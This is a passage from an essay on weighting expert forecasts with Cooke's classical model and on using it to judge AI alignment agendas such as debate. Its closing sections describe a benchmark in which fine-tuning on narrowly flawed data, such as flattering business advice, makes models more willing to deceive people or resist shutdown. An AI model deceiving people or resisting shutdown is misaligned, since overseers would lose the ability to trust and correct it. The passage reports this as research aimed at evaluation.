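Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, which a chi-square variable exceeds with probability 0.83. Expert B always says 48, 50 and 52. Four of the true values fall in B's first bin, one in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth, so I(s, p) is 1.06 and the calibration score is about 0.0001.

A's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get with ten questions, because a perfect match to p would require half a true value in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane note that a perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. No result fits p better than A's, so a perfectly calibrated expert is certain to do at least as badly, and an exact calculation would give A a score of 1.

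A ten-question test catches only severe overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contained the truth just 70% of the time, with misses equally likely on either side, the expert would still score above 0.05, a common pass mark, about 70% of the time. If the ranges contained the truth only half the time, the expert would pass about a quarter of the time. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because differences within panels are usually large. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for a study with up to 35 target questions.

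### Rewarding narrow ranges

An expert could be perfectly calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the second score measures informativeness. The analyst first sets a background range for each question. This is normally the smallest interval containing all the experts' numbers and the truth, if known, extended by 10% of its length at each end. For percentages, it can simply run from 0 to 100. If r is the fraction of the background range that each of an expert's bins takes up, then

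information score = Σ p × ln(p/r),

averaged over the seed questions. Someone who says 5, 50 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 scores zero, since those numbers treat every value as equally likely. A's bins take up 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale, so A scores

2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.55.

B's much narrower range scores 2.58. Both scores are realistic, since Hanea and Nane found values from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in past studies.

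The true answer affects this score only when it stretches the background range, so anyone can score high by giving very narrow ranges. The score also depends on where the middle number falls, not just on the distance between the outer two. An expert who says 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, the same as one who says 40, 50 and 60, because the first has put 45% of the probability into a gap of two points. The rest of the panel affects the score too. If one member gives an absurdly high upper limit, the background range stretches and everyone else looks better informed.

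### From two scores to one weight

The classical model multiplies the scores:

weight = calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then divides each weight by the total. The table adds an expert C, who always says 40, 50 and 60, and leaves out the cut-off for now.

| Expert | Truths in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of influence |
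|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 32.5% |
| B | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 2.58 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.949 | 67.5% |

C is as well calibrated as A, with ranges half as wide, and gets about twice A's influence. B's ranges are a tenth as wide as A's, which makes B's information score nearly five times higher, but B's calibration score is more than 8,000 times lower. Narrowing the ranges further wouldn't help B. Each halving adds only about 0.6 to the information score, so B would need more than 7,000 halvings to match A's influence, and the three true values that B's ranges do contain would soon fall outside them.

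The weighting is designed to favor calibration over information. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by being confident.

Calibration also dominates the weights when differences in calibration scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same outer numbers on ten questions and differed in only four of their medians. The first had a calibration score of 0.83. The second scored 0.39 because those four medians exactly equaled the truth, which the method counts as falling in the bin below the median. Hanea and Nane warn against concluding that the first expert is much better calibrated. The formula would still give that expert roughly twice the weight, even though the second was, if anything,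 more accurate.

The last step is the linear pool, in which the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Suppose the target question is what percentage judges will get right after watching debates between next year's models. A says 30, 50 and 70, B says 78, 80 and 82, and C says 50, 60 and 70. If each expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin, A and C each see about a 4% chance of a result above 75%, while B sees a 95% chance. Equal weighting would give a pooled chance of 35%, but performance weighting gives 4% because B's weight is close to zero.

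### Where to put the cut-off

Cooke describes three ways to set the cut-off. The analyst can use a conventional threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight. The third way is to try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, score the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information.

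Optimising usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert got all the weight. A fixed threshold can also exclude most experts. Cooke reports in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would have passed a threshold of 0.05, or about three on a panel of twelve.

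Cooke and Goossens tell worried clients that the knowledge of an expert given zero weight was "already contributed by other experts". That may be true when the experts share evidence, but it is harder to believe on a panel about debate, where a learning theorist and a psychologist may know different things. And if the weighting leaves only one expert, and that expert helped to invent debate, few critics would accept the result. For alignment agendas, it seems better to announce a fixed threshold beforehand and publish the optimised and equally weighted answers alongside the main one.

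### Can an expert game the score?

Cooke designed the weights so that, over many questions, experts can expect the most influence by giving their true beliefs. A cautious expert might give ranges so wide that the truth never falls outside them. With ten questions, the result might be (0, 5, 5, 0), which scores well at 0.55. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the score drops to 0.0001, because the truth should fall outside a 90% range about ten times in 100. The wide ranges also lower the expert's information score, however many questions there are. An expert who shades every answer upwards to make an agenda look good will also score worse, because too many true values will fall below their medians.

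Without a cut-off, the product of the two scores would not reward honesty, even in the long run. Searching without constraints for the weights that give the pool the best score would be even worse. When Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data, the weights often had little to do with how well each expert had done.

The proof applies to the long run, though, and ten questions are far too few for that. It also assumes that experts see the questions as independent. If eight of the ten seed questions concern the same AI model, one surprise about that model could ruin an honest expert's score.

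The weights also can't discourage dishonesty on questions that nobody will score. A debate researcher could answer the seeds honestly, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate on the target. Hanea and Nane observe that experts can recognise some seed questions about the past but may not recognise those about the near future. Mixing future seeds in with the targets makes this cheating harder. It wouldn't help with a question about 2050, because experts would know it isn't a seed.

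### Different weights for different questions

The weights so far are global, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the expert's information score for each question instead of the average, so experts can reduce their influence on a question by giving a wide range. If expert C said 10, 50 and 90 on one target while A kept 30, 50 and 70, C's information score there would be 0.04, and C's share of the weight would fall from 67.5% to about 6%.

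Item weights suit a subject like debate, where someone may know the theory well but have little idea how companies choose their training methods. But they work only if people know the limits of their knowledge. Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training in giving probabilities. Hanea and Nane report that item weights produced a more informative pool than global weights in 57% of 74 studies, but a better calibrated one in only 21%. Analysts normally use global weights unless item weights do markedly better on the seed questions.

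### Dropping one expert or one question

The analyst checks how much the result depends on particular experts or seed questions by removing them one at a time and recalculating. In the Dutch study of office rents, one of the investor's portfolio managers had received all the weight. Removing a seed question changed the pooled answer in 8 of 16 cases, by about as much as the experts differed from one another. The investor's rent forecasts therefore depended heavily on which rent indices the organisers happened to include as seed questions.

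The cause was a second manager who ranked just below the first. Combining the first and third managers would have scored better than the first alone, but the rules don't allow an analyst to skip a better calibrated expert and include a worse one. Without certain seeds, the second manager fell behind the third, and the third could join the pool.

Hanea and Nane use the same check to argue that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Experts with zero weight still help set the background range, which affects everyone's distributions. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert reduced the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. This is weak evidence that the expert's presence helped, because the drop is no larger than the gap between 0.83 and 0.39 that they warn readers not to take seriously. A funder can learn more from how far the answers to the target questions moved in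 the check.

### When the answer is yes or no

All of this needs quantities, but most of the questions on the debate sheet ask for the probability of an event. An organiser could turn some of them into quantities. The sheet asks whether judges will be right at least 10 percentage points more often with debate. Experts could instead give three quantiles for the improvement. If someone says −4, 6 and 20 points, an improvement of 10 or more falls partly in the third bin and partly in the fourth, so its probability is

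0.45 × (20 − 10)/(20 − 6) + 0.05 = 0.37.

The organiser gets a probability for the yes-or-no question and can combine the experts' probabilities using weights from ordinary seed questions. The figure depends somewhat on the assumption that probability is spread evenly within each bin. Fitting a bell curve to the expert's upper two numbers instead would give about 0.32.

Other questions are harder to convert. "How many of the three leading developers will use debate?" has only four possible answers. Hanea and Nane describe the same difficulty with an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number the expert can give for the 5% quantile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. Asking for the year in which researchers will prove a theorem fails if an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that they never will. A loss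 of control to AI either happens or doesn't, so the organiser can't turn it into a quantity by choosing different units.

The classical model has a second version for events, in which experts sort them into bins labelled 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The analyst then checks whether about 5% of the events in the first bin happened, about 15% in the second, and so on. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, give the rule of thumb that every bin should have at least four expected yeses and four expected noes. The 5% bin alone would need 80 events, and all ten bins would need 288, so it isn't surprising that this version has had only a couple of real applications.

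Hanea and Nane tried to reduce that number with a new score, and compared the score with two versions of Cooke's on forecasts of world events. One volunteer's 15 forecasts matched the outcomes very poorly, but all three scores were above 0.93. The new score has another weakness, because it uses only the total number of events that happened. An expert who gave 5% to ten events that all happened and 95% to ten that didn't would get top marks, since the expected total of ten is correct.

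The Brier score avoids bins altogether, but it doesn't measure the same thing as calibration. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two imaginary weather forecasters over 1,000 days. Both give each probability from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of days whenever the forecast is below 50%, and on 99% whenever it is above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. (Nane and Cooke use a scale that doubles both numbers.)

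They conclude that scores like this were not designed for evaluating or combining experts and are generally unfit for it. That seems too strong, because which forecaster is better depends on the decision. Someone who took an umbrella whenever rain was more likely than not would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and 75% with the first. But someone who needed accurate probabilities would do better with the first. An insurer who covered the 100 days forecast at 55%, and priced the cover accordingly, would expect 55 claims. They would get 55 with the first forecaster and 99 with the second. A funder choosing between agendas mostly needs to tell the promising ones from the rest, which is what the second forecaster is good at.

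### What ten yes-or-no questions reveal

A more serious problem with the Brier score is that it depends partly on luck. Suppose an organiser weights experts by how far their Brier score falls below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and gives no weight to experts who score higher. A perfectly calibrated expert says 80% for each of ten independent events. The table shows what could happen.

| Events that happen | Chance of this result | Brier score | Weight |
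|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0.28 or more | 0 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The expert's skill is the same in every row. Yet the weight could easily be 0.03, 0.21 or nothing at all.

Comparing two experts on the same questions removes some of the luck, but not enough. Suppose ten events each have a 50% chance, and one expert says 50% every time while the other says 40% or 60% at random. The second expert will still get the better Brier score 38% of the time. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) extends this comparison to longer tests, where the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time after 100 questions and 2% after 400.

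Picking the single best person from a group is harder still, because more people have a chance to be lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate forecaster never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. Aldous assumed that forecasters' errors were independent, which isn't true of real forecasters. Luck would matter less in a panel of twelve, but more with ten questions instead of 100.

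Small tests also reward exaggeration if only the top scorers get any influence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which is about forecasters' incentives, not AI alignment, describes a simulated tournament with ten yes-or-no questions. Forecasters who pushed their probabilities towards 0 or 100% did better than honest, highly skilled ones, and so did lucky forecasters with no skill. MacKay explains that the Brier score encourages honesty only if the reward rises in proportion to it. A prize for first place violates that condition, and so does cutting weights off at zero.

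An organiser might therefore prefer to test the experts on quantities and use the resulting weights for yes-or-no targets as well. Hanea and Nane (2021) advise against this. They say that seeds should have exactly the same format as the targets, since there is no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Those studies didn't test yes-or-no probabilities, so skill with quantities might still carry over to them, but a funder would be guessing that it does.

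For the debate panel, it makes sense to turn the accuracy test into a quantity and use performance weights for it, while weighting everyone equally on the proof, adoption and loss of control. The organisers can still keep Brier scores for the yes-or-no forecasts that resolve, but at 20 questions a year they would need 20 years to reach MacKay's 400 questions.

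## Does performance weighting beat a simple average?

In other fields, where researchers have run enough expert panels to compare the two, performance weighting usually beats a simple average. The size of its advantage depends on how researchers test it and what they want from the answer. A simple average works better than people expect because different experts' mistakes partly cancel out. Performance weighting gives up some of that cancelling to rely mainly on the experts who did best on the seed questions.

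### Testing the weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with a simple average across 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects from ice sheets to invasive carp. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Each method's score was the product of its calibration and information. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high.

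That result overstates how well performance weighting works, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the pool. An expert who is lucky on ten seed questions gets a large weight, and the pool then scores well because of the same lucky answers. Optimising the cut-off on those questions makes this bias worse. Without optimisation, equal weights had the better calibration score in 30% of the studies.

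The answers to target questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation on the seed questions instead. With ten seed questions, they set the weights using eight (the training set) and scored the pool on the other two (the test set). There are 45 ways to choose the two, so they did this 45 times and averaged the scores.

Performance weights beat the simple average on this test in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about one time in a thousand. The typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 1.4. Part of that fall may come from the shorter test, because two questions can't separate good calibration from bad as sharply as ten.

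Colson and Cooke trained on 80% of the questions because smaller training sets gave erratic weights, unlike those in the full study. That choice also happens to favor performance weighting, which beat the simple average in only 19 of the 33 studies when they trained on 20% of the questions. But it won in at least 22 studies at every training-set size from 50% up. On a measure that covers all sizes, it won in 23 of the 33 studies, and in 54 of 73 once they added 40 older ones.

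Results for single studies are much less reliable. In the San Diego study, performance weights easily beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, but scored less than half as much as equal weights in cross-validation. Nebraska was the only study in which equal weights won on the original test, but performance weights won there in cross-validation. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run the test on their own panel and use equal weights if performance weights lose. This rule is reasonable to announce in advance, but it would often lead to the wrong choice on a panel with ten seed questions.

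### Clemen's objection

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, made the first serious challenge by testing whether performance weights still worked on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that often about one time in five. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

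Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that Clemen's method was unfair to performance weights. Removing a question takes influence away from the experts who answered it well, just before the pool has to predict it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Over all ten tosses they do equally well, so the pool says 50%. If you remove one tail, the first expert looks four times as good, and the pool gives the missing tail a chance of only

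0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The same thing happens with every toss. The example somewhat exaggerates this bias, because equal weights are ideal for a fair coin and should win anyway, but by less. Colson and Cooke's splits have a milder version of the bias, so their results may slightly understate the advantage of performance weights.

In another test, Cooke took the 13 older studies with at least 16 usable seed questions, set the weights on one half of each study's questions and scored the pooled estimates on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting beat the simple average in 20 of the 26 comparisons. This is better evidence than Clemen's 14 studies, but weaker than 26 independent comparisons would be, because each panel appears twice.

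### What the weights improve

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) is the largest update, covering 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 seed questions. In cross-validation, performance weighting outperformed a simple average in 42 of the studies, typically by a factor of 1.6.

Performance weighting's whole advantage came from narrower ranges. Performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the test questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Cooke and colleagues call the loss in calibration modest, but a rough calculation suggests that readers would notice it. On tests of two or three questions, if only the outer limits are wrong, a score of 0.54 corresponds to 90% ranges that contain the truth nearly 90% of the time, and a score of 0.43 to ranges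 that contain it about 75% of the time.

In return, performance-weighted ranges are about half as wide as equally weighted ones. An organiser probably couldn't get the same result by halving the equally weighted ranges, because if the errors followed a bell curve, the halved ranges would contain the truth only about 56% of the time. So performance weighting favours experts who know more, as well as making the pool more confident. But a funder should expect the truth to fall outside a performance-weighted 90% range more than 10% of the time.

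### Best estimates

Many readers want only a single number. Cooke and colleagues compared several ways of getting one from the experts' answers. The table shows their main results, converted to typical error size, with the simplest method's error set to 1.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' medians | 1.00 |
| Pool their distributions with equal weights and take the median | 0.68 |
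| Pool their distributions with performance weights and take the median | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for ranges and pooling whole distributions, which doesn't require any seed questions. Performance weights reduce the error by only another 12% or so, and Cooke and colleagues seem to have measured this on the same questions that set the weights. (They describe the improvements as 46% and 65%, but those figures say how much larger the simplest method's error was. The reductions are 32% and 39%.)

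One panel of 48 experts shows why pooling distributions helps. They estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of their medians up to 533, but both pooled distributions had medians close to 200. The median of the experts' medians might have done just as well, but Cooke and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

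Other evidence on best estimates is mixed. Cooke's 2008 reply mentions an earlier analysis that found no significant difference between the two kinds of pool. Colson and Cooke cite a later analysis in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions came from recombining the answers in 62 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

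Equal weights are, unsurprisingly, hard to beat here. Suppose twelve experts make independent errors, and one of them is better than the other eleven, who are equally good. The best expert alone beats the average only if the others' typical error is more than √13, or about 3.6, times as large as the best expert's. For N experts, the threshold is √(N + 1). Errors that the whole panel shares don't change this, because neither method removes them. A weighted average can beat equal weights with a smaller gap in skill, but only if the weights are roughly right.

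For a yes-or-no question, such as whether developers will adopt debate by 2032, the expert gives only a probability, so performance weighting loses its main benefit because there is no range to narrow. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, reports the closest test, using data from the forecasting tournament in which researchers tested the IDEA protocol. The organisers put the previous year's best forecasters together in one group without telling them. That group was more accurate than the others, but not by a statistically significant margin. Weighting its members by performance improved its forecasts slightly more, but only on the questions used to set the weights, and again not significantly. A funder therefore has little reason to prefer performance weights for the yes-or-no questions about debate.

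### Adding the weights to the IDEA protocol

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested whether performance weights would have improved the results of the Great Barrier Reef trial. They converted the volunteers' answers to 13 of the questions into medians and 90% ranges.

Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights left calibration about the same, with the typical group scoring 0.36 under equal weights and under most versions of performance weights. The ranges narrowed by about a tenth of the background range, but with optimised weights, some groups' best guesses were less accurate than those of a typical individual. The study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, so even these modest gains may be overstated.

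In the reef trial, Hemming and colleagues made a simpler change that helped more than performance weighting: they pooled the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. IDEA analysts normally average the experts' lower limits and their upper limits, which can hide disagreement. In the trial, 90% ranges made that way contained the truth 77% of the time, and pooling the distributions raised this to 85%.

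The trial also showed that calibration scores can depend heavily on how analysts handle zeros. The true answer to two questions was zero. The method requires an expert's three numbers to differ, so the analysts replaced zeros in the experts' answers with tiny numbers such as 0.00001. A true answer of zero then fell just below the range of any expert who had given zero as their lowest value. When the analysts changed the two true answers to 0.000011, the typical calibration score rose from 0.36 to above 0.53 for every method except averaging the limits.

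### How noisy are the weights?

Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, more than most panels have. They calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, it ranged from 0 to 100%. Leaving out a different three questions could therefore have given all the weight to a different expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

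In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, de Nooy (2025) removed one expert or one seed question at a time from the same 49 studies. Calibration scores became stable at 21 experts for performance-weighted pools and at 32 for equally weighted pools. Item weights became steadier with 17 or more seed questions, but global weights showed no clear trend. These thresholds are rough because few of the studies were that large. A panel of twelve experts assessing debate would be well below both expert thresholds.

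A pool can also be stable without being accurate. If one expert has all the weight, removing any of the others leaves the pool's calibration score unchanged, so the result looks robust even if that expert is wrong about every target question.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is hard to build. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

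The data partly answer the doubt about reliability. Performance weights keep beating the simple average in cross-validation, so experts who do well on some seed questions must tend to do well on others. But the training and test questions both come from the organisers' list of seeds, so cross-validation can't show that the seeds measure the skill that the target questions need. Bolger and Rowe's objection still stands on that point.

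If a seed question takes 20 minutes, answering 15 takes each expert five hours, or 60 hours in total for a panel of twelve. Somebody also has to find the questions. Hemming and colleagues had trouble thinking of reef measurements that would arrive within three to six months, even though agencies monitor the reef closely. They also found the standard software difficult to use. This is little work relative to a grant the size of Resolution's $160 million, but it would be hard to justify for a student project.

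Seed questions are useful even if the organiser weights everyone equally. They show whether the pool's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time or, say, only 60%, and Hemming and colleagues see this check as the method's main merit. An organiser who has the resources for seed questions should therefore ask them, score both the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools, and publish the results.

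### Reputation as a shortcut

Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting experts by anything other than performance, including citations, peer ratings and self-ratings, although citations and peer ratings would be much easier to use. The reef trial supports this advice, since neither experience nor reputation predicted who was most accurate. Citations have an additional problem for alignment agendas. The most cited researchers on debate, for example, are likely to be the people who proposed it, so weighting by citations would mostly give more influence to insiders.

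Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy in the forecasting tournament. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who gave narrower ranges around their probabilities were not reliably more accurate. Activity was a more promising guide, as people who posted more comments and shared more sources tended to have better Brier scores. Taking part in the discussion may have improved their forecasts, or good forecasters may have had more to say. In either case, if an organiser announced that comments would count towards the weights, people would post more of them to raise their own weight.

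### When to use the weights for an alignment panel

Performance weighting can only help if the experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they do by shuffling the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, a thousand times per study. If real experts differed only by luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, and luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real differences in skill.

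This result does not refute the view that equal weighting is at least as good, although they argue that it does. Experts can differ even when there are too few seed questions to show who is better.

To do much better than equal weighting, performance weighting also needs at least one well-calibrated expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights in cross-validation, compared with 1.2 times when it was lower. Only about a quarter of the experts passed the usual threshold, so a panel of five drawn at random would have about a one in five chance of including nobody who passed, compared with about one in forty for a panel of twelve. This is a good reason to recruit twelve people, even if most end up with little weight.

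The panel also needs enough seed questions, though nobody has established how many. Colson and Cooke found no relationship between the number of seed questions and the advantage of performance weights, but none of the studies they analyzed had more than 17. Hanea and Nane recommend 15, which looks like a bare minimum given how far the weights moved in the ice-sheet study with 16.

Performance weighting also needs seed questions that test the same skill as the target questions. If a panel is predicting how accurate judges will be in next year's debate experiment, results from similar experiments are a fair test, and performance weights should give a narrower range that is still fairly reliable. If the target is whether debate will work on a system far more capable than its judges, it is much less clear what a fair test would be. Without one, the organiser should weight everyone equally.

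## What could serve as seed questions, and how well are they answered?

An organiser who wants to weight the debate panel by performance needs at least 15 seed questions, and the weights can be no better than the questions. Alignment researchers have no seed questions as convenient as those based on rent indices in the Dutch property study. But since 2025, several teams have written large sets of questions about the results of AI experiments, and some have tested how well human researchers judge what will work.

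### What a seed question needs

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and takes the same kind of judgment as the target question. The experts don't know its answer, which is already settled or soon will be. The organiser also needs enough seed questions to tell a skilled expert from a lucky one.

It is hard to find seed questions that meet all of these requirements. Everybody has already read the best-established results. The experiments most like the target, such as training a very capable model by debate, are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. It is easy to run hundreds of small experiments on small models, but predicting their results may take a different skill.

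The choice of seeds also affects whose opinion counts most. Suppose all 15 are about fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new data. Researchers who fine-tune models will probably outscore the learning theorists, and the pooled answer will lean towards their view of debate. That is reasonable if the target question is about the result of a training run, but not if it is about whether somebody will prove a theorem. For theorists, an organiser could ask which of a set of unpublished mathematical statements, some of them false, are true.

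### Finding answers that nobody has read

Alignment researchers often post their results online, and colleagues discuss them within days, so a seed question about last month's paper would partly measure how much each expert reads. The organiser can ask experts whether they already know the result and drop the answers of those who do, but an expert may have heard it in a talk and forgotten where their hunch came from.

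Unpublished experiments avoid this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used them in *TasteVal* to compare the research judgment of AI models with that of 24 human experts. They built eight research tasks from scratch, spent about 30 hours on each, and have kept the details secret. The experts read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, knowing only roughly what their problem would be. An organiser could build tasks the same way, or ask laboratories for results they never wrote up. Failed experiments would be especially useful. Papers mostly report methods that worked, so an expert could do well on published results by always predicting success.

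However, new experiments can take a lot of researchers' time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested a forecasting system on 33 unpublished comparisons from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. At that rate, 15 seed questions would take about 1,550 hours.

Rewriting published results is an easier option. Wen and colleagues describe a neuroscience study that used a language model to change the findings in published abstracts but not the background or methods. The task was to tell the original from the altered version. This method can turn almost any paper into a question, but experts who have read the paper may recognize the original. Others may pick the more coherent version without predicting the result. Even a small fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B, got more than 80% right.

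The safest seed questions for a panel on debate are about experiments that nobody has run yet, because there is no answer to leak. The organiser has to wait for the results, but can save money by using experiments a team already plans to run.

### Over 5,000 questions about training data

The closest thing to a ready-made bank of seed questions for alignment is AlignmentForecastBench, from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026). It grew out of the surprising discovery that fine-tuning a model on data with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. For example, a model that learns to flatter business owners might also become more willing to deceive people, and reading the data often isn't enough to tell whether this will happen.

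Each question is whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or resisting shutdown. To find out, Chen and colleagues gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer, before and after fine-tuning. The model answered each of these 20 times. The outcome is yes if the share of bad answers rises by a statistically significant amount that also exceeds the model's usual drift after training on harmless data.

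The test used 426 questions about the five strongest models and datasets set aside for it. About 22% of the answers were yes. The table shows each forecaster's AUROC, which is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to a randomly chosen one whose answer is no. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
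|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier answers | 0.68 |
| How often each failure appeared in earlier runs, and nothing else | 0.71 |
| Frontier models that also saw results for weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| The "decomposed forecaster" | 0.80 |

Frontier models did poorly when they had only a description of the model, a sample of the data and the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance.

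The decomposed forecaster replaces the overall judgment with four numbers. One AI model reads the dataset and writes a report, and another scores how coherently the data push towards the failure in question (γ). The highest of these scores across all the failures shows how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general (B). The other two numbers are how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs (α) and how often the model gave bad answers before training (b). Measured in standard deviations from their averages, they combine as follows:

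z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 12% when all four numbers are average, and rises to 48% when γ and B are each one standard deviation above average. The negative weight on γ means little, since γ and B almost always rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues fitted these weights to results from 12 weaker models, so the test was whether the formula still worked on stronger ones.

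The formula's Brier score was 0.134. Predicting 25% every time, roughly the share of yeses in the earlier runs, would have scored 0.17. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers, it ranked the questions almost as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was 0.206, worse than that of the constant 25% prediction.

The fourth row of the table shows that knowing which failures are common is enough to beat every frontier model that had to answer directly. But that knowledge doesn't help in comparing two datasets on the same failure, where it scores exactly 0.5. An organiser should tell every expert how common each failure is, because otherwise the seed questions will mostly measure who happens to know that.

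The comparison included no human forecasters. Putting some of these questions to a panel of alignment researchers could show whether they forecast better than the models, and better than a formula with four inputs.

### Turning one item into a seed

One dataset in the benchmark contains 1,000 business conversations in which the assistant enthusiastically approves of flawed plans. A seed for the debate panel could read like this:

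*A team will fine-tune GPT-4.1 on these conversations. Before training, it picks the answer that weakens human oversight 3% of the time. What will the percentage be after training?*

The 3% is invented but typical of the untrained models. Everyone would see the same sample of the conversations and a few of the multiple-choice questions. An expert might give 2%, 5% and 25% as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

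Asking for a quantity suits Cooke's classical model, which needs far fewer seed questions when they ask for quantities than when they ask for a yes or no. It also avoids a problem with the benchmark's rule, which can count a very small rise as a yes. Among the yeses from datasets that weren't harmless, 15% involved a rise of less than one percentage point. An expert who predicted "almost no change" in one of those cases would have been right for practical purposes, but would have been marked wrong on a yes-or-no question.

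The 5,000 questions are not independent tests, because a dataset that causes one kind of failure usually causes several, and an expert who misjudges it will get many questions wrong at once. The organiser should therefore take only one or two questions from each dataset. There are also fewer distinct datasets than the total of 32 suggests. Sixteen are versions of two public datasets, most of them with different amounts of flawed data mixed in. Another six are harmless, and they almost never produce a yes because Chen and colleagues used them to set the threshold for one. That leaves twelve datasets, ten flawed and two public, which is fewer than the 15 seeds the panel needs.

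The organiser would need some new datasets because the existing results are public. Making them needn't take long, since language models wrote the flawed conversations in the benchmark.

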